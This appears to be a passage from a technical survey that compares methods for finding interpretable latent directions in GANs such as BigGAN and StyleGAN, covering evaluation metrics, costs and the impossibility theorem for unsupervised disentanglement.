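If objects fill 70% of the picture on average after zooming in and 20% after zooming out, Δμ is 0.5. The experiment used 100 categories, with 200 images for each step, and kept the steps small enough for the images to remain reasonably realistic. Zoom had little effect on robins, which appear at much the same size in photographs, and far more on laptops, which appear at many sizes. The table gives the correlation between the spread in the photographs and Δμ.

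| | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved path | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All eight correlations are positive and statistically reliable, but modest. Squaring them shows that, on the straight paths, the spread of the data accounts for 8% to 35% of the differences between categories, so most of those differences have other causes.

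A second experiment gives more direct evidence because it changed the training data. Jahanian and colleagues trained one small GAN on handwritten digits and another on the same digits plus zoomed, shifted and rotated copies. Directions in the second GAN matched the intended edits more closely, and the digits kept their shape over longer steps. Training the generator and the direction together helped further. Neither method worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so it is uncertain whether they would help a generator like BigGAN.

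Another cause is that a long straight step takes z outside its usual range, and splitting z into chunks makes this worse. A perpendicular step of 6 increases the length of the whole vector only from about 11 to 12.5, or 14%. But if the whole step falls in the first chunk, that chunk's length increases from about 4.5 to 7.5, or by two-thirds, so the first layer receives an input far outside its normal range.

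Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues avoid this with a path that has an end. Instead of adding the same vector again and again, they repeat the step

z → Mz + q

where q is the vector from their first-layer formula and M is a diagonal matrix that shrinks each entry. Suppose one entry has M = 0.5 and q = 1. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and starting from 4, it goes to 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Both sequences approach 2. In general the path ends at (I − M)⁻¹q, whatever the starting point.

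In the original BigGAN, the step applies only to the first chunk. Every zoomed image therefore ends with the same 20 numbers in that chunk but keeps its own 100 numbers in the other chunks, which preserve much of its colour and texture. After five steps, these images had a better FID than those from the straight paths, but the zoom or shift was slightly weaker. The curved paths of Jahanian and colleagues also have endpoints, but all the paths for a given category end at the same unnatural picture.

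### What viewers named

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the labels themselves by looking at the pictures. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, instead asked online workers to describe in their own words what changed. They used a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories, and studied four of those categories: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

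For each of 64 latent vectors, they looked for 20 directions that change the features of one chosen layer as little as possible, so that the image would change at one level of detail rather than at all levels together. Workers saw an image before and after a step of 6 along a direction and described the difference in a sentence or two. One described added snow and an "electric blue" sky with eerie clouds.

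The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once and only 122 occurred in all four categories. Among the terms that occurred more than 20 times, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects such as "tree", and 20% described geometry. Words for colour and light made up half of the attributes. Geometry has a much smaller share here than among Voynov and Babenko's learned directions, but their figure is a share of directions rather than terms. A search that holds a layer's features still will also tend to avoid changes of layout.

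A description usually mentions several changes, so Schwettmann and colleagues had to work out a direction for each word. They assumed that an annotated direction is approximately the sum of the directions for its words. If a direction (1, 1) has the description "red, tall" and a direction (1, 0) has the description "tall", then "red" must be (0, 1). With thousands of descriptions the sums cannot all hold exactly, so they minimised

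‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of D is an annotated direction, W records which words appear in each direction's description, and each row of E is the direction for one word. The second term keeps rare words from getting long, unreliable vectors.

In a test of the result, new workers saw a picture and four edited versions of it, and chose the version that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

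| Test | Share correct |
|---|---|
| New images from the same category | 0.66 |
| Images from another category | 0.39 |
| Two words combined | 0.44 |

Within a category, people clearly recognise the directions that correspond to the words. Among the most frequent words, they recognised attributes best (0.79), then objects (0.64), then geometry (0.47). Geometry may have scored lowest because words such as "space" and "angle" fit many different changes. The directions transfer much less well to other categories. Schwettmann and colleagues write that people still recognised the concept "a majority of the time", but the average they report is 0.39. Some failures were unavoidable because the concept doesn't fit the new category, such as kitchen appliances in a lake. Other transfers were surprisingly successful, such as snow in a medina.

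Schwettmann and colleagues compared their layer-based starting directions with GANSpace's and with random ones, using ten descriptions of each direction. Workers used 3,156 different words for the layer-based directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for the random ones. They agreed with one another slightly less about GANSpace's directions than about random ones, by measures of both shared wording and shared meaning. Evidently, people don't always describe a direction in the same way even when it changes a layer strongly.

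The procedure also worked on a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, where people picked the right picture 61% of the time for barns and 62% for lakes. Lakes are the only scene that ImageNet and Places share. Workers described the same number of directions for each, using 867 distinct terms for the ImageNet lakes and 1,167 for the Places lakes. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet generator was trained on fewer and less varied scenes, which would fit the limits that Jahanian and colleagues measured.

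## How the methods compare, and what the measurements can show

Four papers show edits from competing methods side by side on BigGAN. In each, researchers who had proposed one of the methods ran the comparison and chose which pictures to print, without scoring the edits. Most of the numerical comparisons use other generators.

### Side-by-side edits on BigGAN

Peebles and colleagues sampled six golden retrievers and compared three ways of turning them: their own rotation direction, Voynov and Babenko's, and the single entry z₁₁. For the two learned directions, they first removed each dog's component along the direction n,

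z − (nᵀz)n

which gave all six dogs the coordinate zero along n. Then they added the same multiple of n to each dog. If that coordinate alone set the pose, the dogs would face the same way and turn together. They did so with the Hessian penalty direction. With Voynov and Babenko's direction they faced different ways, and so did dogs that shared a value of z₁₁.

This test is stricter than checking whether a direction turns a dog. Suppose a unit vector u sets the pose and a perpendicular unit vector v has no visible effect. A step along (u + v)/√2 turns every dog, but removing each dog's component along that direction leaves it with a coordinate of (zᵤ − zᵥ)/2 along u. This coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.71, so most of the variation in pose remains. Voynov and Babenko's direction could therefore rotate dogs well and still fail to align them. Alignment matters for giving several dogs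 the same pose, but much less for editing one picture.

The conditions of the comparison also favoured the Hessian penalty. The search for its directions used only golden retrievers, while Voynov and Babenko do not mention restricting theirs to one category. Peebles and colleagues also moved the dogs from −16 to 16 along Voynov and Babenko's direction, although the search that found it used steps of at most 6. A step of 16 increases the length of a typical latent vector from 11 to about 19.

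*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* compares zoom directions using a row of edited dog pictures for each method. The steps run from −2.5 to 2.5 for OroJaR and the Hessian penalty but from −8 to 8 for Voynov and Babenko's direction, which also changes the dog's colour. All three directions have length 1, so the edits along Voynov and Babenko's direction go more than three times as far. The colour change could come from the direction itself or from the larger distance. Comparing the methods at steps that enlarge the dog by the same amount would have shown which.

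Yüksel and colleagues compared LatentCLR with GANSpace on images of huskies for zoom, rotation and background change. They started both methods from the same picture and used the step settings that the GANSpace paper published for each direction, which avoids the risk of choosing poor settings for GANSpace. They warn that step sizes do not convert directly from one method to another. They compared LatentCLR with SeFa only on faces.

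Tzelepis and colleagues compared their curved paths with Voynov and Babenko's straight paths of the same length for zoom, rotation and background removal. They picked their own paths by hand, but the straight ones were examples that Voynov and Babenko had chosen to publish. The curved paths changed the pictures more, which makes them more efficient but not necessarily better at isolating the intended change.

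The set-ups differ in almost every respect:

| Method | BigGAN version | Categories used in the search | Steps in the search | Steps in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor | 128 pixels | No single category | −6 to 6 | −8 to 8, for human ratings |
| Hessian penalty | 128 pixels | Golden retrievers or churches | −5 to 5 | −16 to 16 for the reconstructor's direction |
| OroJaR | 128 pixels | Golden retrievers or churches | 1 | −2.5 to 2.5, but −8 to 8 for the reconstructor's direction |
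| WarpedGANSpace | 128 pixels | No single category | A range of positive and negative steps | Equal lengths for both methods |
| GANSpace | 512 pixels, deep | Huskies | None | Set separately for each component |
| LatentCLR | 512 pixels, deep | Bulbuls | A chosen distance α | GANSpace's own settings for GANSpace |

The first four rows and the last two use latent vectors of different lengths, so a direction from one group won't fit the other's generator. The same step size also means different things across methods. LatentCLR draws its latent vectors from a narrowed distribution (a truncation of 0.4), so a step of 3 takes them further outside their usual range than it would take an untruncated sample. GANSpace measures its steps in standard deviations of a component.

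### Variation predictability

Zhu and colleagues devised a score that needs neither known factors nor an encoder. They generate many pairs of images that differ in one latent entry, train a network on a small share of the pairs to identify that entry, and report its accuracy on the rest. The small training share (1% for two sets of rendered shapes, 10% for faces and chairs) makes it harder for the network to learn to recognise mixtures of factors.

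The OroJaR paper reports this score, in percent, for generators trained with different methods and for SeFa, which only picks new axes in the ordinary generator. dSprites is a set of simple white shapes with five known factors. The last row is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of latent entries.

| | Edges+Shoes | CLEVR-Simple | CLEVR-Complex | CLEVR-U | dSprites |
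|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 15.5 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 40.2 | 30.9 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 | 28.7 | 27.9 | 40.1 | – |
| SeFa | 24.1 | 58.4 | 30.9 | 42.0 | 48.6 |
| Hessian penalty | 28.6 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 79.2 | 48.5 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 | 76.9 | 48.8 | 90.7 | 54.7 |
| Guessing | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

OroJaR has the highest score on every dataset, but SeFa's results are more relevant to a frozen BigGAN because they show the gain possible without changing the generator. On CLEVR-Simple, the better axes found by SeFa raised the score by 31 points, while retraining with the Hessian penalty raised it by 44. On CLEVR-Complex, which has two objects and ten factors, the gains were only 5 and 17 points. Frozen generators may therefore have fewer interpretable directions to find as scenes become more complicated.

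The score has a flaw when a generator has more entries than it needs. If m of K entries have distinct effects and the others have none, the network can identify the m entries but can only guess among the rest, so its accuracy cannot exceed (m + 1)/K. On CLEVR-Simple, the OroJaR paper counts five active entries out of twelve for OroJaR and six for the Hessian penalty, which would cap their scores at 50% and 58%. Both methods score far above these caps. Either the evaluation excluded the "inactive" entries, or those entries still have effects that a network can detect, in which case the score rewards differences that no person would notice.

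### Re-scoring edited faces

Re-scoring uses a classifier to measure what an edit changed. Shen and Zhou trained a network to predict facial attributes, moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction and recorded how much each attribute's score changed. They compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, the label-based method of Shen and colleagues, on a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces.

| Direction | Change in its own attribute, InterFaceGAN | Change in its own attribute, SeFa |
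|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SeFa nearly matched the supervised method, InterFaceGAN, on pose and gender but not on the other two attributes. SeFa's gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's. Even with labels, InterFaceGAN's age direction changed the gender score by 0.35.

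Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on faces. SeFa scored 0.38 in re-scoring and GANSpace 0.33. When users judged which method changed an attribute more adequately, they chose SeFa 59% of the time. The FIDs were nearly identical (7.36 and 7.43), as expected when both methods use the same generator.

Yüksel and colleagues got different results on StyleGAN2 faces, editing 500 images per attribute. Moving against the smile direction lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05 with GANSpace, 0.11 with LatentCLR and 0.50 with SeFa. But they used a step of 3 for SeFa and GANSpace's own settings for GANSpace. Larger steps usually change the score more, so SeFa's weaker effect may come from a shorter edit. These figures also don't measure side effects, which Shen and Zhou's table includes.

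Tzelepis and colleagues dealt with the step problem by giving all paths in a ProGAN the same length. They followed each path from 100 latent vectors and correlated the position along it with the outputs of several attribute classifiers. They divided the correlations for each path by their total, so that a path affecting only one attribute would score 1 for that attribute.

| Attribute | Curved paths | Voynov and Babenko | GANSpace |
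|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head sideways | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Tilting it up or down | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Skin colour | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Hair | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The curved paths led on three attributes, tied on one and trailed slightly on skin colour. Their advantage in range was much larger, as they turned the head through 44 degrees, compared with 19 and 18 for the other methods. For each attribute, however, the researchers selected the path with the highest correlation and reported that correlation, which favours methods with more paths to choose from.

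Ren and colleagues used a score that combines how well an edit changes the target attribute with how well it preserves the others. On StyleGAN2 faces, their method, DisCo, scored 0.591, compared with 0.549 for Voynov and Babenko's method, 0.534 for SeFa and 0.517 for GANSpace. Voynov and Babenko's method ranked second only because of one attribute, youth, on which it scored 0.627 and the other methods scored about 0.51. In three of these four papers, the new method did best overall. In the fourth, by Yüksel and colleagues, it did about as well as the best existing method.

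### Benchmarks with known factors

Khrulkov and colleagues did not need attribute classifiers because they used datasets whose makers had set every factor of variation. They trained StyleGAN2 on each dataset and took ten directions from each method. They described each image by the ten coordinates of its latent vector along those directions. To describe real images, they trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict these coordinates. Then they computed the mutual information gap (MIG).

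Khrulkov and colleagues also tested their own method, DeepSpectral, which takes the directions with the largest effect on a middle or late layer at one fixed latent vector. Ren and colleagues later repeated the tests with the same settings and added DisCo. The table gives the average MIG from both papers, with the earlier paper's figure before the slash.

| Method | Cars3D (3 factors) | 3D Shapes (6 factors) | MPI3D (7 factors) |
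|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 / 0.136 | 0.188 / 0.121 | 0.160 / 0.163 |
| SeFa | 0.137 / 0.083 | 0.216 / 0.307 | 0.198 / 0.183 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 / 0.118 | 0.398 / 0.356 | 0.155 / 0.093 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 / 0.086 | 0.160 / 0.168 | 0.073 / 0.097 |
| DisCo | – / 0.179 | – / 0.512 | – / 0.222 |

The two papers rank the methods differently. On Cars3D, SeFa came second of four in one paper and last in the other. Each figure averages 25 to 40 runs, but the standard deviations are often a third of the average or more, and much of the variation comes from retraining the GAN with a different random seed. The methods have been compared on only one BigGAN generator, so their ranking could easily change on another.

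The ranking of the methods also depends on the score. Ren and colleagues report DCI disentanglement alongside MIG, and it measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor. On Cars3D, GANSpace had the highest MIG of the four older methods and the lowest DCI, while SeFa had the lowest MIG and the highest DCI. The two scores treat duplicate coordinates differently. If two coordinates both track an object's colour perfectly, the MIG for colour is zero because there is no gap between them, but DCI penalises neither. A search that returns several versions of the same useful edit therefore gets a low MIG, even though the duplicates would matter little to someone editing pictures.

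DisCo leads partly because it searched for 64 directions over 100,000 iterations, while Voynov and Babenko's method got only a short search for ten. The Hessian penalty has no score. Khrulkov and colleagues tried their own implementation, got no convincing results and planned to return to it once the official code was available. Ren and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison.

These benchmarks show that searching for directions in an ordinary generator can compete with special training. On Isaac3D, a set of rendered scenes with nine factors, SeFa reached a MIG of 0.448, while two versions of a StyleGAN trained to separate factors scored 0.328 and 0.404. But the comparison used only one ordinary generator.

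It is also unclear how far the results apply to BigGAN, which lacks the learned network that transforms z in StyleGAN2. The searches ran on that network's output, and DisCo's MIG score fell from 0.55 to 0.24 when Ren and colleagues ran it on z instead.

### When a metric favours a method

Voynov and Babenko's method optimises reconstructor accuracy (RCA) as part of its objective, so the directions it learns should score well on RCA. The RCA ranking of the alternatives is more informative. Tzelepis and colleagues list the RCA figures below for BigGAN, and the second column gives the share of directions that Voynov and Babenko's assessors judged interpretable.

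| Directions | RCA | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Random directions score higher on RCA than the coordinate axes, but people found the axes interpretable more than three times as often. The axes probably score lower because many of them make small changes to colour or texture in the same block, and a network easily confuses these changes. A random direction changes layout, colour and texture together, which gives the network more to recognise.

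The share of Hessians whose largest entry lies on the diagonal is closely related to the quantity that the Hessian penalty minimises, so it can show that the training worked but not that the result is disentangled. On CLEVR-Complex the share rose even though one latent variable came to control both objects' colours. InfoGAN, which has no Hessian term, reached 90% on CLEVR-1FOV, slightly more than the fine-tuned generator's 88%.

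Perceptual path length favours OroJaR in the same way. Halving all of a generator's responses to the latent vector cuts its path length to about a quarter and OroJaR's penalty to a sixteenth. The OroJaR paper acknowledges that the penalty also regularises path length, and reports a path length of 6.7 on CLEVR-Simple, compared with 39.7 for the Hessian penalty and 64.5 for the ordinary ProGAN. SeFa leaves path length unchanged but more than doubles variation predictability.

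A method can still score below its competitors on a metric that resembles its own objective. On dSprites, a GAN that Zhu and colleagues designed around variation predictability scored 39.1 on that metric, below SeFa, the Hessian penalty and OroJaR. This result comes from the OroJaR paper, so the GAN may not have been tuned as carefully as OroJaR.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, examined these problems on a much larger scale. They trained more than 12,000 autoencoders across six methods and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for every setting. Of the six disentanglement metrics, all but modularity agreed with one another, strongly on some datasets and only mildly on others. Random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no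 reliable way to identify good models without access to the true factors.

That last finding applies to direction searches too. Someone has to choose the number of directions, the range of steps and the layers, usually by looking at the edited pictures. This is a form of supervision, even when the search itself uses no labels.

### Costs

| Method | Reported time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
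| SeFa | Under 1 second per generator | Shen and Zhou |
| DeepSpectral | A few seconds per direction | Khrulkov and colleagues |
| Average distance Hessian | 1 to 10 minutes | Wang and Ponce |
| LatentCLR | About 20 minutes on two graphics cards | Yüksel and colleagues |
| GANSpace | 1.5 hours, or 14 hours | Härkönen and colleagues, or Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues |
| Voynov and Babenko | 10 hours | Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues |
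| Hessian penalty | About 33 hours | Wang and Ponce |

The times come from different computers and different versions of BigGAN, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Voynov and Babenko's method requires 6.4 million generated images (100,000 updates with 32 image pairs each), while SeFa requires none. LatentCLR's reported time is hard to reconcile with its stated settings. Three rounds of 100,000 iterations in 20 minutes would mean 250 iterations a second, each with 16 latent vectors and 32 edits. The 100,000 may be the number of latent vectors rather than iterations.

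Even 33 hours is a short time if the search is run once for a generator that many people use. Speed matters more when repeating a search over many categories or layers. But 120 directions take as long to inspect whether a fast or a slow method found them.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can be sure of finding the true factors from images alone. They showed that for a latent vector z with at least two independent entries, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere.

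When a generator's inputs are independent standard normal numbers, rotating them can mix their effects without changing the distribution of pictures. Suppose z₁ sets an object's colour and z₂ its position, and let w hold their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The entries of w are also independent standard normal numbers, so a second generator that computes z from w and then runs the first generator will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But each of its inputs changes both colour and position. A method that uses only the pictures cannot determine which generator made them, so if its answer separates the first generator's inputs, it mixes the second's.

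The same trick works for distributions that rotation would change. If the entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normally distributed value, rotate, and convert back. A 45-degree rotation takes (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82), and the new entries are still independent and uniform.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible dataset and generator, but a method may still work on the data and networks that people use. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point, noting that real generative models may have structure that favours one solution over the others. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and argue that researchers should state which ones they rely on.

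### What a frozen generator adds

A search in BigGAN uses more information than the theorem assumes, because the mapping from z to images is known. Rotating the latent space is therefore harmless to most of the methods. The Hessian penalty, SeFa and OroJaR select the rotated versions of the same directions, which produce the same edits. Moving along a given coordinate axis, however, produces a different edit after the rotation.

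A curved remixing of the inputs is a more serious problem. One example rotates every two-entry vector z around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its length. Each circle around the origin maps to itself, so the distribution stays normal. In a generator built on the remixed inputs, (1.57, 0) gives the picture that the original generator produced from (0, −1.57). Moving from the origin to (1.57, 0) changes the colour at first, but by the end the original colour has returned and the position has changed. The straight colour direction has become a spiral, so no search for straight lines could recover it.

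Straight interpretable directions therefore exist only if training happened to produce a generator that has them. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, but the network's design may. To behave like the spiral generator, a network would have to learn an extra twist that does not improve its pictures. In experiments by Jahanian and colleagues, straight paths did about as well as curved ones, which suggests that BigGAN has not learned much of a twist, at least for simple edits.

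BigGAN's architecture narrows the possibilities further. In BigGAN-deep, every layer that receives z multiplies all of it by a matrix, so adjusting those matrices can cancel any rotation exactly. Rotations of its 128 latent numbers have 8,128 free angles, and the architecture fixes none of them. The original BigGAN splits z into six chunks of 20 numbers. Its matrices can cancel a rotation within a chunk but generally not one that mixes chunks, which leaves 6 × 190 = 1,140 free angles instead of the 7,140 for rotations of all 120 numbers.

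### Recent identifiability results

Work from 2025 and 2026 clarifies which conditions would exclude the spiral and the rotation. Matthes and colleagues examine the condition that the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular and have length 1 everywhere. This rules out the spiral, since a twist stretches some directions more than others, but still allows rotations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* uses independent component analysis to remove rotations in autoencoders, but that method does not work on a GAN's normally distributed inputs.

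BigGAN does not meet the condition of equal lengths, because the eigenvalues of its distance Hessian are very uneven. SeFa and OroJaR need that unevenness to single out directions, but the Hessian penalty can sometimes do so without it. Take a generator with three pixels,

(cos z₁, sin z₁, z₂)

The generator's Jacobian columns are perpendicular and have length 1 at every point, so OroJaR's penalty is zero for every rotation of the axes. The Hessian penalty is zero along the original axes, because no pixel depends on both inputs. After a 45-degree turn, the mixed second derivatives of the first two pixels are −½ cos z₁ and −½ sin z₁. These are never both zero, so the Hessian penalty is positive and can be used to tell the original axes from the rotated ones. This works only because the generator curves along z₁ but not z₂.
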